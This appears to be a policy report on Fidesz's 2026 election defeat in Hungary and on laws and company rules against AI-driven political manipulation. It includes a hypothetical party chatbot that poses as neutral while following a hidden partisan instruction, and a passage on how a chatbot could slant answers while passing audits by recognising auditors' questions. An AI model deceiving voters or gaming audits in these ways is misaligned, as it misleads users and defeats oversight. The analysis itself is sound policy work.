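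Each of Fidesz's winning campaigns since 2010 had one dominant theme, according to Telex's *We were deceiving ourselves* (2026), an investigation based on nearly 20 anonymous sources. In 2010 it was the record of the previous governments, in 2014 cuts to utility bills, in 2018 migration, and in 2022 the war in Ukraine. Shortly before the Russian invasion in 2022, the opposition's candidate for prime minister said he would send Ukraine military aid if NATO decided to. Fidesz's media then repeatedly said that the opposition would drag Hungary into the war. Péter Krekó, the director of Political Capital, says in Lakmusz's *Experts’ takeaways from the Hungarian election* (2026) that in 2022 more than half of voters believed an opposition government would send men to the front.

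State television was no more balanced in 2026. International election observers reported in ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) that the government and Fidesz together received about 65 percent of news airtime on the public channel M1, mostly in a neutral or positive tone. The main opposition party, Tisza, received 29 percent, and most of that coverage was negative. State media had effectively barred Tisza's leader, Péter Magyar, for the previous 18 months, according to ABC 17 News.

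### The final result

Tisza won 141 of the 199 seats in parliament with 53.2 percent of the national list vote, according to *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary* (Hispán, 2026), a report for the Council of Europe. Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 52 seats with 38.6 percent, and the radical-right party Mi Hazánk won the other six.

Early reports gave Tisza fewer seats than it finally won because it overtook Fidesz in three constituencies only after officials had counted absentee and embassy votes. Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026), published two days after the vote, put Tisza's share of the seats at nearly 70 percent. The final share was 71 percent. Some analyses give Tisza 55.8 percent of the vote, but that figure excludes postal ballots, about 84 percent of which went to Fidesz.

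Ésik (2026) argues in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán* that Orbán kept his base, but citizens who had seemed permanently passive outvoted it. The numbers support only part of this. Turnout rose from about 70 percent in 2022 to almost 80 percent in 2026, while the share of registered voters who voted for Fidesz fell from about 38 percent to about 31 percent. If Fidesz had kept all 38 percent, higher turnout alone would have cut its share of the vote from 54 percent to just under 48. The rest of the fall came from a net loss of about a fifth of its voters.

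### A challenger from inside the party

Magyar was a Fidesz insider until February 2024, when he attacked the government in an interview on the YouTube channel Partizán. The country was then in uproar because the president, an ally of Orbán, had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child sexual abuse. Orbán's earlier opponents had mostly come from a divided left, but Magyar presented himself as patriotic and centre-right, as Fidesz did, and promised to end corruption and repair public services.

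Fidesz struggled to find a line of attack against Magyar. According to Telex, a team of 15 to 20 people searched his speeches for statements to use against him and found nothing. In early 2025, Orbán moved to ban the Budapest Pride parade and restrict civil society groups, partly hoping that Magyar would side with liberals and look like one of them. Magyar called these subjects irrelevant and went on talking about hospitals and prices.

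Tisza first led in the polls in October 2024, according to 444's *Viktor Orbán takes control of his re-election campaign himself* (2025). The table shows how the gap developed. The November 2024 figure comes from Telex's *The situation is tense* (2025). The polls covered people who had chosen a party. Two companies ran them, so small differences between the polls mean little.

| Date | Measure | Tisza's lead over Fidesz (percentage points) |
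|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | European Parliament election | −15 |
| November 2024 | Medián poll | 7 |
| December 2025 | 21 Research Center poll | 17 |
| April 2026 | Parliamentary election | 15 |

Tisza took the lead while Fidesz could still buy unlimited online advertising, and more than a year before the most notorious AI videos appeared. Tisza's lead in December 2025 was about as large as its eventual margin of victory. Events in the last few months before the election may have kept Fidesz from recovering, but they can't explain how it fell behind.

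The best causal evidence concerns Magyar's national tour before the 2024 European election. *Challenging the ruler by visiting the voter* (Rácz, Bódi and Kovalcsik, 2026) compared settlements he visited with similar ones beyond the reach of his rallies. Tisza's vote share was 3.1 to 3.5 percentage points higher where he had visited, and support for Fidesz was lower. This is a large effect for a campaign event, perhaps because many people knew little about Magyar and could not see him on state television.

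Before the 2022 election, activists tried to get around the state's media by delivering a printed newsletter with independent news door to door. Drucker and Gáspár (2025), in *Print It Yourself!*, found that it slightly raised turnout and the opposition's vote share but did not reduce support for Fidesz. The newsletter mobilised people who had lost interest in politics, whereas Magyar's rallies seem to have also won over some government supporters.

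### Messages that could not explain away prices and corruption

The Hungarian economy had stagnated since 2022, as RTÉ notes, and the European Union was withholding billions of euros over corruption and the rule of law. Inflation had been exceptionally high. According to Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box?*, Orbán combined tax cuts and foreign investment with generous benefits for pensioners and the middle class in the 2010s, but after the pandemic the government had less money to spend and living costs rose sharply.

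Fidesz first tried to win voters back with new benefits. In 2025 it announced cheap mortgages for first-time buyers, income tax exemptions for mothers and an extra month's pension. It also claimed that Tisza was secretly planning large tax rises. Support for Fidesz grew slightly in the summer, but the gain had disappeared by December. In January 2026, a survey by Századvég, the government's favoured research institute, found that the war in Ukraine ranked high among people's worries. The campaign therefore returned to the war, the subject that had worked in 2022.

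Fear of war fell this time. In a Policy Solutions survey cited by Political Capital, the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war dropped from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026. In Political Capital's own survey, 78 percent of government supporters believed that Kyiv and its Western allies wanted to pull Hungary into the fighting, but 62 percent of the whole population did not. The warning was probably harder to believe after Hungary had stayed out of the fighting for four years. Fidesz's friendly relations with Moscow had also become a weakness, especially after reporters published details of conversations between Hungarian and Russian ministers.

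Ágnes Urbán, who directs Mérték Media Monitor, now thinks that she and her colleagues may have "overestimated the role of the propaganda media a bit". She told Lakmusz that Viktor Zsiday had predicted the Fidesz vote fairly closely from economic data. Krekó objected that economic explanations alone are too simple, since false beliefs had outweighed economic interests in earlier elections. One accurate forecast can't settle how much propaganda mattered. If Zsiday based it on earlier elections under Orbán, it would already include whatever votes propaganda usually added.

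Surveys suggest that domestic problems mattered but don't isolate a single cause. In January 2026, Medián (2026) asked people to explain their choice of party in their own words. The most common answers were a wish to change the government (17 percent) and a hope for change (16 percent). Other people mentioned their livelihoods or corruption. In a separate survey described by Good Authority, voters cared only slightly more about domestic issues than about foreign policy.

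After the election, 49 percent of respondents in another Medián survey named corruption as a reason for Orbán's defeat, according to Daily News Hungary. Answers given after a landslide are less reliable because people may adjust their memories to fit the result. Telex's *66-25* (2026) reported that within days of the vote, 59 percent of respondents recalled voting for Tisza, noticeably more than actually had.

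### When Orbán no longer seemed certain to win

Many Hungarians who disliked Fidesz had come to believe it would win whatever they did. According to Veridica's *Fidesz starts election campaign in apparent disarray*, the party's billboards once simply read "Viktor Orbán, the prime minister of Hungary". By June 2025, however, Medián found that 42 percent expected Tisza to win and 38 percent expected Fidesz to. That month, 53 percent thought Magyar would be a competent prime minister, compared with 44 percent for Orbán.

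Kuran's theory of hidden opposition helps explain why such expectations matter. Ésik describes villages where local party bosses controlled jobs and people kept their faces blank when politics came up. Once Tisza signs appeared in the windows of ordinary homes, opponents of the government could see that some of their neighbours agreed with them. Tisza then won constituencies in the north-east that most analysts had thought safe for Fidesz.

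Voting in secret is less risky than protesting, so fear of being alone can't be the whole explanation. Expectations also affect whether an opposition vote seems wasted. Suppose 40 percent of a constituency supports Fidesz and the other 60 percent splits equally between two opposition parties. Fidesz wins because each opposition party gets only 30 percent. If Fidesz's opponents all expect one of the two parties to be the stronger challenger, they can unite behind it and win by 20 points. Several opposition parties withdrew their national lists in 2026 to help Tisza, and only five lists remained, the fewest since 1990.

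The evidence for this explanation is suggestive. Polls show that expectations changed before the election, but Magyar's growing popularity would have changed them anyway. Nobody has measured how many votes the expectation of victory added.

### Online media and early warnings

Independent journalists had lost most of their places in print and broadcasting, but they could still publish online. Several television journalists moved to the online outlet Partizán. Pressing Issues' *How Hungary's Independent Media Helped Defeat Orbán* quotes the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, who considered Partizán very hard for the government to shut down. In March 2026, the investigative site Direkt36 published an interview with a police captain who described secret service operations against Tisza. A week later, an army captain told Telex about a planned military mission to Chad that he said Orbán's son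 had promoted. These interviews came too late to create Tisza's lead, but they supported accusations Magyar had been making for two years.

Magyar also had a more active audience than Orbán on social media. His 50 most popular Facebook posts in the first months of 2026 received 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. Fidesz published two to three times as much as Tisza on some platforms but still attracted less engagement. These figures don't show whether the posts changed votes, since people tend to react to politicians they already like.

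Magyar often warned his supporters of smears before they appeared, sometimes using leaks from inside the government's communications operation. Political Capital thinks this prebunking made later attacks less believable and may have discouraged pro-government media from fully using an alleged sex video of two Tisza politicians. Journalists and security experts gave similar warnings about Russian interference.

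Experiments make this explanation plausible, but no one compared Hungarians who had heard the warnings with those who had not. The Russian campaigns may also have failed because they were poorly executed. *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation is Not a Political Magic Trick* (Fülöp and Teczár, 2026) describes fake news sites, linked to a Russian group, that published stories so far-fetched that even pro-government media ignored them. Paid promotion brought those stories to at most 100,000 users.

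### The loss of online advertising

In autumn 2025, Meta and Google stopped accepting political advertisements in the European Union because of new transparency rules. In the first nine months of that year, Fidesz politicians, government bodies and their allies had spent €9.2 million on political advertising in Hungary, 87 percent of all such spending on the two companies' platforms.

Fidesz tried to replace the advertisements with volunteers. It told its constituency chairs each to recruit hundreds of supporters for an online "Fight Club" that would spread its posts. One politician told Direkt36 that he had met his quota only by signing up his child and an 80-year-old neighbour. Candidates also got around the ban. In January 2026, 14 Fidesz candidates ran 181 advertisements on Facebook, and the company removed only the 19 it classified as political.

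Even so, the total amount of advertising fell sharply. Urbán says it is "hard to overestimate" the importance of the change, and suspects that Fidesz would otherwise have spent huge sums on discrediting Tisza's little-known local candidates. That could have worked, since voters are generally easier to persuade about unfamiliar candidates. But Krekó points out that in 2024 Fidesz spent more on online advertising than anyone else in Europe and still did worse than it expected. The withdrawal probably made it harder for Fidesz to catch up and may have widened its margin of defeat.

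### The AI videos

Krekó, Demény and colleagues report in *Hungary's 2026 Election* that Fidesz and its allies used AI-generated video more heavily than any party in an earlier EU election. One video showed Magyar taking a phone call from the president of the European Commission. The most notorious showed a little girl waiting for her father to come home from the war while soldiers captured and executed him. Two Fidesz pages posted it on Facebook, where the posts had about 714,000 and 842,000 views. An outlet with ties to a smaller opposition party also made AI videos showing invented postal voters supporting Fidesz.

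Political Capital surveyed 1,000 adults by telephone between 23 and 26 March 2026. It found that 73 percent of social media users had seen manipulative AI-made political content. Of those who had seen it, 37 percent said it had fooled them at some point, and 52 percent had been unsure whether a video was real. Among all respondents, 90 percent considered using such content in politics entirely unacceptable.

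The survey did not measure the videos' effect on votes. The true share of people fooled may be higher than 37 percent, because people can't report fakes they didn't recognise. Disapproval doesn't prove that the videos failed. Fülöp and Teczár think that most viewers could easily tell Fidesz's videos were artificial, but that the frightening images stayed with them. The fall in fear of war is better evidence that the campaign did not spread its main message, although that fear might have fallen further without the videos.

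### Leaders who believed their own polls

In early March, Századvég predicted that Fidesz would win 66 of the 106 single-member constituencies in a good case and 54 in a bad one, but Fidesz won 10. A few days before the election, another Századvég survey put Fidesz two points ahead, while Medián was forecasting a two-thirds majority for Tisza. According to Telex, even Nézőpont, another institute close to the government, was recording Tisza's rise, but Fidesz's leaders preferred to believe Századvég.

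Political Capital concludes that Fidesz spent years telling the public that Orbán was unbeatable and came to believe it. This fits the inside accounts, though defeated politicians have reasons to blame pollsters and campaign managers, and Fidesz's communications director rejected parts of the story. The leaders also knew for much of the previous year that they were in trouble, since their campaign manager told Orbán in 2025 that his methods could no longer win, and resigned. Better polls might have led to a better campaign, but Fidesz would still have faced high prices and Magyar's challenge.

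### How much the evidence can explain

Surveys taken before the vote show that many people considered Magyar competent, expected him to win and rejected the government's story about the war. Analysts have attributed the election result to these beliefs, the warnings or the loss of advertising, but these are interpretations they formed mostly after they knew the result. If Fidesz had won narrowly, researchers might now cite the same AI videos as proof that deepfakes are powerful. Fülöp and Teczár go further and call any attempt to attribute an election result to disinformation or its failure "empirically unprovable".

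Much of the data also comes from one research group, Political Capital. It wrote the most detailed study of the defeat and conducted the survey on AI, and its director is a main source for several other accounts, including an article in Social Europe. The group also lists itself among the organisations whose warnings about Russia helped to protect voters, so it is partly judging its own work. The Medián polls, the observers' reports and the study of Magyar's rallies are independent of the group. They support its account of his rise and the biased media better than its account of prebunking and AI.

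### Did propaganda fail, or did it work for sixteen years?

Fidesz won 38.6 percent of the vote after years of stagnation and scandal, and most of its supporters still believed its central claim about Ukraine. These facts count against the common view that its defeat proves propaganda doesn't work. Krekó argues that propaganda was essential to the party's earlier victories, and he was surprised by how quickly it lost its "magic". If he is right, propaganda helped keep Fidesz in power for 16 years, which few democratic parties achieve.

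Fidesz's earlier victories don't prove that propaganda worked either. The party had a growing economy for much of the 2010s, weak and divided opponents, and an electoral system that gave it 135 of 199 seats for 54 percent of the vote in 2022. Any of these could have kept it in office even with less favourable media.

Propaganda may have had the same effect on the vote when Fidesz won as when it lost. Suppose media control always added 8 points to the party's vote. If Fidesz had 46 percent support without it, the party would win 54 percent and stay in power. If bad government and a better opponent cut that support to 31 percent, the same 8 points would bring it only to 39. Propaganda would seem to have stopped working, although its effect had not changed. The true figure is unknown, and the fall in fear of war suggests that at least some messages did become less effective. Most likely, media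 dominance helped Fidesz win when other conditions were favourable but could not make up for losing so many of them at once.

### What Hungarians had that citizens of closed autocracies lack

Hungarians could vote their government out because officials counted the votes honestly. Observers gave positive ratings to 119 of the 122 counts they watched. Large-scale fraud would have been easy to detect, because party representatives sat on the commissions at almost all polling stations and the election office published results for each station from the evening of the vote. Orbán conceded that night, and when late votes reversed three Fidesz victories, officials gave the seats to Tisza.

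An opposition party could also register, travel the country and hold rallies. Independent pollsters could publish figures that contradicted the government's, so opponents could learn how many people agreed with them. Journalists could work online, and foreign companies outside Orbán's control ran the largest social media platforms. Officials who accused the government in public took a serious risk but could find outlets willing to publish them. In China, the government can block all of this, and a citizen who stops believing its propaganda has no rival party to vote for.

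The election was still unfair. ODIHR criticised the ruling party's use of state resources, and the electoral system, which had long given Fidesz a larger share of seats than of votes, did the same for Tisza. If Tisza's lead had been smaller or the opposition had been divided, the same popular anger might not have been enough to remove the government.

Observers received credible reports of vote buying and of pressure on people who depended on public work schemes or social services, including many Roma. Review of Democracy's *The Dependence Paradox* (2026) found that, across settlements, support for Fidesz rose almost linearly with the share of residents who had at most eight years of schooling. Settlement-level data can't show how individuals voted or why. But in places where a mayor could decide who got work, a vote for Fidesz may have reflected dependence on the local authorities as much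 as belief in what was broadcast on state television.

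## Laws and company rules against mass manipulation

When Hungarians voted in April 2026, European Union law already covered political advertisements, large online platforms and state interference in the media. Even so, state television favoured the government, and the government's allies spread AI-made videos on Facebook. Other laws and company policies cover manipulative AI systems, fakes, automated calls and language models themselves. Many of these rules are too recent for anyone to have measured their effects.

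### Paid messages

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, every political advertisement, online or offline, must carry a clear label and disclose who paid for it, what it cost and whom it targeted. The regulation also prohibits targeting based on sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or political opinions. Online platforms that use other personal data for targeting need each user's explicit, separate consent. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU cannot buy political advertisements. National authorities enforce most of these rules, and fines can reach 6 percent of a company's annual turnover.

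The regulation leaves most political advertising legal, but Google and Meta stopped selling it in the EU. Kroeber-Riel (2024) gave three reasons for Google's decision in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*: the definition of a political advertisement could cover a very wide range of issues, there was no reliable data on local elections in 27 countries, and technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. Meta, in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), objected mainly to the limits on targeting, which it said would make advertisements less relevant.

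Who Targets Me's *Meta and Google's Ad Ban Upends Political Campaigning in Europe* compares Meta to a food maker whose label warns of traces of nuts, because the company can't guarantee that its targeting is free of sensitive data. An automated system that shows an advertisement to people who resemble those who have already clicked on it may select members of a religious group, even if the advertiser never asked for them.

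Researchers tested how well the companies enforced their own bans on political advertising during Cyprus's parliamentary election in May 2026. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes how they searched the platforms' advertising libraries for the names of 753 candidates and their parties. They found at least 2,457 political advertisements on Meta's platforms and 887 on TikTok, which has banned such advertising worldwide since 2019. They found 15 on Google, all from one advertiser.

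The difference is probably that Google verifies the account holder's identity, while Meta asked buyers whether their advertisement was political but did not check whether they were candidates. One candidate kept advertising on Meta after 19 violations. Meta could evidently have done more, because within 30 hours of meeting the researchers it issued 687 takedown notices. Its previous single-day record was about four. The study took two people about a month each.

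Enforcement was no better in Hungary, where the withdrawal had cut off the largest buyer of political advertising. Liberties' *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) reports that one pro-government group launched 183 advertisements on Meta's platforms after the ban. Meta eventually classified 84 percent as political, often after they had reached many people, and the group resubmitted some with small changes. Hungary had no working authority to enforce the regulation during the campaign, so the sponsors also faced little risk of penalties from the state.

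Whether a ban makes elections fairer depends on who would have bought the advertisements. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, suggests that a ban may reduce the advantage of rich parties, because parties' shares of advertising spending correlate with their shares of the vote. This is weak evidence, since popular parties also raise more money. Kroeber-Riel argues that cheap online advertisements are particularly valuable to small campaigns. Both claims can be true, because a ban hurts a governing party that outspends everyone as well as an unknown challenger who has no other way to reach voters.

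In October 2026, the Commission launched a pilot of a public archive of online political advertisements. Liberties wants it to keep advertisements that platforms later remove, because investigators most need to see those.

### Manipulative AI systems

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative systems and has applied since 2 February 2025. National authorities can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains that a system breaks the ban only if it meets all of several conditions.

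Suppose a party offers voters a chatbot that calls itself a neutral election guide but has a hidden instruction to favour the party. The table applies the conditions to this case.

| Condition | Does the chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system | Yes; the party uses one |
| It works below conscious awareness, or is purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Probably; it poses as neutral |
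| It aims to distort behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable; voters lack facts they expected to receive |
| It leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes for some voters, though nobody may know which ones |
| It causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful |

A randomised experiment could show that the chatbot changed five votes in every hundred without identifying the five voters. That might be enough to show distortion, because the ban covers distorting the behaviour of a group as well as of one person. The harm condition is harder to meet. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) lists physical, psychological and financial harm, and a vote for a different party does not obviously fit any of them. An openly partisan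 chatbot that chose its facts selectively would probably not meet the deception condition either.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban requires intent. According to Privacy World, the Commission's guidelines require the company that supplies or uses the system to intend significant harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* states that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. The wording quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* covers systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, which favours the second reading, but the same sentence refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques. The answer matters for models that developers trained to persuade and that invent facts as a result, although nobody asked them to lie. The guidelines aren't binding, so only a court can settle the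 question.

The Act also classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk. Their makers will have to assess risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, but lawmakers have postponed these duties until December 2027. The category excludes tools that voters never encounter directly, such as campaign-planning software. It also excludes general-purpose chatbots unless their makers intend them for political influence.

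The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expanded the list of banned practices to include systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban can apply even if a company never intended such images, provided they were a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacked reasonable safeguards. A similar test for political deception would cover a chatbot whose most persuasive settings predictably produce false claims, but it would be much harder to apply because a court can recognise a sexual image more easily than a manipulative argument.

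### Labels for AI-made material

Article 50 of the AI Act requires transparency about AI but doesn't restrict what people use it for. The Act's July 2026 amendments delayed one of the article's main duties for existing systems. The dates below come from Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026) and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

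| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | Companies that supply chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-made output so that software can detect it | Companies that supply generative systems | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Label deepfakes, and AI-written text published to inform people about public matters | Whoever uses AI to make the material | 2 August 2026 |
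| Let people check watermarks without trying each company's detector in turn | Companies that supply generative systems | 2 February 2027 |

By December 2026, all but the last of these duties had started. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed a voluntary code on how to comply.

The rules exempt much of the material described in earlier sections. A chatbot's reply that only one user sees needs no public-interest label, even if it concerns an election. Text also needs no label if a competent person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Under the code, text shorter than about 150 words needs no watermark, which exempts most social media comments. People who run covert operations can ignore the rules or use a model that adds no marks.

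According to Paul, Weiss, the Commission's guidelines require AI agents to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. This requirement is more promising because a voter who learns that an AI works for a candidate has a reason to expect a one-sided account. Experiments with labels found that voters who learn only that a text comes from an AI may still weigh its arguments as before.

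### American deepfake laws in court

The United States has no federal law on deepfakes in political advertising, so states have written their own. Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) counted 29 states with such laws in effect in August. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, and Maryland bans them all year. The other states require disclosure, and Colorado and Utah ask for details such as who made the deepfake and when.

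Courts have blocked several of these laws, wholly or in part.

| Law | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported near an election | Federal judge struck it down, August 2025; the state appealed |
| California AB 2839 | Allowed lawsuits over deceptive AI-made election content, with an exception for labelled satire | Same judge struck it down, August 2025 |
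| Hawaii Act 191 | Banned recklessly distributing deceptive AI-made political advertisements in election years unless they carried a disclaimer | Federal judge struck it down, January 2026 |
| Minnesota | Made it a crime to spread certain deepfakes within 90 days before an election | Appeals court refused to block it, February 2026 |
| Montana SB 25 | Required disclaimers on negative AI-made political advertisements | Federal judge blocked it for two plaintiffs, September 2026 |

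The California cases began with a video that Christopher Kohls made and labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". His lawyers write in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* that the disclaimer required by California's AB 2839 was too large to fit on his videos. Judge John Mendez ruled that such a disclaimer would "kill the joke", and that the law censored speech and forced people to speak.

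In Montana, a political committee used AI to add pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that three candidates complained under the state's law. The court found that the law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint, but its ruling protected only the committee and its treasurer, so other people in Montana still have to comply.

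American courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The state must show that it has a compelling reason and that no less restrictive measure would work. Judges have accepted fair elections as a compelling reason, but the deepfake laws failed the second requirement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which the judge found that Hawaii could have corrected false material itself, taught people to recognise it or used its existing laws. The judge also thought that a ban based on the "risk" of changing votes was too vague for speakers to know what was legal.

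Evidence on media literacy and fact-checks partly supports this reasoning, but both help less when a fake appears two days before a vote, as happened in Slovakia. Hawaii's expert raised this problem of speed, and the opposing expert replied that written falsehoods also spread quickly. That is true, but it only means that the problem is wider than deepfakes.

Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* reports that the appeals court in the Minnesota case upheld a decision about standing (who may sue) and whether the challengers needed urgent protection. The ruling therefore does not show that a ban can survive strict scrutiny. A separate challenge by X Corp. is still under way.

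Narrower laws may last longer. Hawaii already prohibits knowingly publishing false information about a candidate's withdrawal or about when and where to vote. That would cover a fake like the Irish news report of Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the presidential race. Since losing in court, Hawaii has also banned advertisements that use deepfakes of people without their consent, and California now requires disclosure on AI-generated images in general.

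### AI calls and texts

In January 2024, a recorded call imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that AI voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The FCC later fined the consultant behind the call $6 million, though a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

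This ruling does not cover most written conversations. The 1991 law requires consent for texts only if the sender uses an automatic dialler, which the Supreme Court interpreted in 2021 to mean equipment that generates phone numbers randomly or in sequence. Campaigns text people on lists of registered voters, so AI texting in the 2026 midterms probably fell mostly outside the rule. A more relevant California law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to influence a vote while misleading people about whether it is a bot. It does not limit how persuasive a campaign chatbot can be if it is openly artificial.

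### Platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates the systems that spread material rather than judging each item. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess how their services could harm elections and public debate, and to reduce those risks. The first companies have had these duties since 2023. The European Commission enforces them and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The duties cover a chatbot only if the Commission classifies it as a very large platform or search engine.

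In principle, this approach suits covert campaigns, whose individual posts may be legal and even true. But Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap Hungary 2026* (2026) found that the three platforms it monitored responded to reports of individual items and did not act on patterns across accounts and campaigns. TikTok concluded that some reported material broke no rules, but did not explain its process well enough for outsiders to check.

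Alliance4Europe treats these failures as grounds for investigation under the Act, not as proven violations. The Commission has opened proceedings against TikTok over political advertising and manipulation around Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential election. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for its poor advertising archive and for obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine shows the Commission will enforce the Act's transparency rules. There is much less evidence that the risk duties have reduced manipulation, partly because platforms control the data needed to measure this.

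### Company rules for language models

Companies that make models restrict influence through usage policies, which set out what customers may do, and safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them.

OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibits political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and efforts to discourage voting. Anthropic used to ban campaign and lobbying material broadly, but its September 2025 policy allows ordinary political content while still prohibiting deception and the targeting of voters. Google's December 2024 policy focuses on deception, including misleading claims about democratic processes. A campaign may therefore be able to use one company's models for work that another company prohibits.

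The companies enforce these rules mainly by finding and closing accounts. OpenAI's reports on covert operations show that this sometimes works, though banned users can move to another model. Chen and colleagues found that the models rarely refuse to argue for a public policy.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on persuasion in their safety frameworks. In December 2023, OpenAI listed persuasion as one of four risks in its Preparedness Framework and ruled out releasing any model that still scored "high" on one of them after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion. In April 2025 it dropped the category and said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The category covers models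 that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. Anthropic acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models in its October 2024 framework but set no threshold for it, because it thought the ability was not yet well enough understood.

Later experiments lend some support to OpenAI's choice, since most of the effect of a single conversation faded and few voters had such conversations. These frameworks concentrate on catastrophes, and persuasion may be better handled by ordinary policy. But dropping persuasion as a category also removes a commitment to measure it before release, and outsiders would have to run a large experiment to learn how persuasive a new version is.

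Usage policies and safety frameworks also do little to restrain a company that wants to influence its own users, because the company writes the system prompt, decides whether the model's resulting behavior breaks its rules, and can change those rules.

### Audits, training data and independent media

Independent audits of chatbot answers are meant to fill this gap. An auditor would ask a chatbot matched questions about rival parties, repeat them over time and compare the answers. This could detect a slant too slight for users to notice. Most participants in the stealth experiment barely noticed the slant in theirs.

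Suppose a fair chatbot gives the government the more favourable answer in half of all matched pairs, and a slanted one does so in 60 percent. A user who compares three pairs learns little, because the chance that all three favour the government is 22 percent with the slanted chatbot and 12.5 percent with the fair one. An auditor who compares 400 pairs should find about 240 that favour the government with the slanted chatbot and 200 with the fair one. The fair chatbot's count would rarely differ from 200 by more than 20.

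A company could pass a simple audit and still slant its answers, either by slanting them only for some users or by recognising the auditor's questions. Auditors would need accounts that look ordinary, and ideally access to the system prompt and a record of changes to it. They would also have to decide what a fair answer is. If one party makes more false claims, an accurate chatbot will correct it more often, and an auditor who demands equal treatment will count that as bias. Publishing the questions and answers would at least let others dispute the auditors' judgement.

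Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, including the web domains that supplied the most text. This summary would reveal heavy use of a state broadcaster's website, but it would miss much of the copied state text that Waight and colleagues found, because most of it came from pages outside known government and news sites. Researchers could look for copied text if they could search the data itself, but companies object that such access would expose trade secrets and copyrighted or personal material.

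Supporting independent media addresses an earlier problem, that citizens and models have little to read besides propaganda. The European Media Freedom Act took effect on 8 August 2025. According to MEMO 98's *[TTPA] Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, it restricts political interference in public broadcasting, requires openness about media ownership and regulates state advertising so that governments cannot use it to reward friendly outlets. These rules closely match the methods Fidesz used. Eight months later, election observers still found Hungarian public television heavily biased, so the law did little against a government that had already captured the media.

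There is better evidence for the value of independent media than for the law. Independent television changed votes in Russia, and local radio helped Brazilian voters punish corrupt mayors. Public money can help such outlets survive and pay for accurate reporting that chatbots can find because it has no paywall. But a government that chooses which outlets to fund can make them dependent on it, as Hungary's did through state advertising. Distributing the money by a fixed formula, or through vouchers that readers give to outlets of their choice, would leave ministers less discretion.

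### Free speech and the power to define manipulation

Most of these measures affect political speech, which democracies protect more strongly than almost any other kind. The case for protecting even inaccurate political speech is that voters are supposed to judge politicians' claims for themselves, and that a law broad enough to cover every misleading fake will also cover jokes, exaggeration and honest mistakes. People who fear prosecution may then stay silent even when their speech is legal. The US Supreme Court has refused to exclude false statements in general from free speech protection, although fraud and defamation remain punishable.

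One European reply is that unrestricted spending can also distort debate. *Online Political Microtargeting* (2025) describes how the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's complete ban on televised political advertising. The court accepted that wealthy groups could otherwise buy unequal access to voters, and that a partial ban would let them hide behind advocacy groups. It also relied on the "immediate and powerful effect" of broadcasting, although experiments find that single advertisements have small effects. The argument about unequal access is stronger, because a rich campaign can repeat a weak message thousands of times. *The regulation of online political micro-targeting in Europe* (2025) notes that Germany combines its ban on paid political broadcasts with free airtime for parties, so they can still reach an audience.

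American law allows some regulation of political persuasion. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on independent election spending by companies and unions but upheld rules requiring advertisers to disclose who had paid. A law requiring campaign chatbots to name their sponsors is therefore more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on deceptive content, because it doesn't restrict opinions or jokes.

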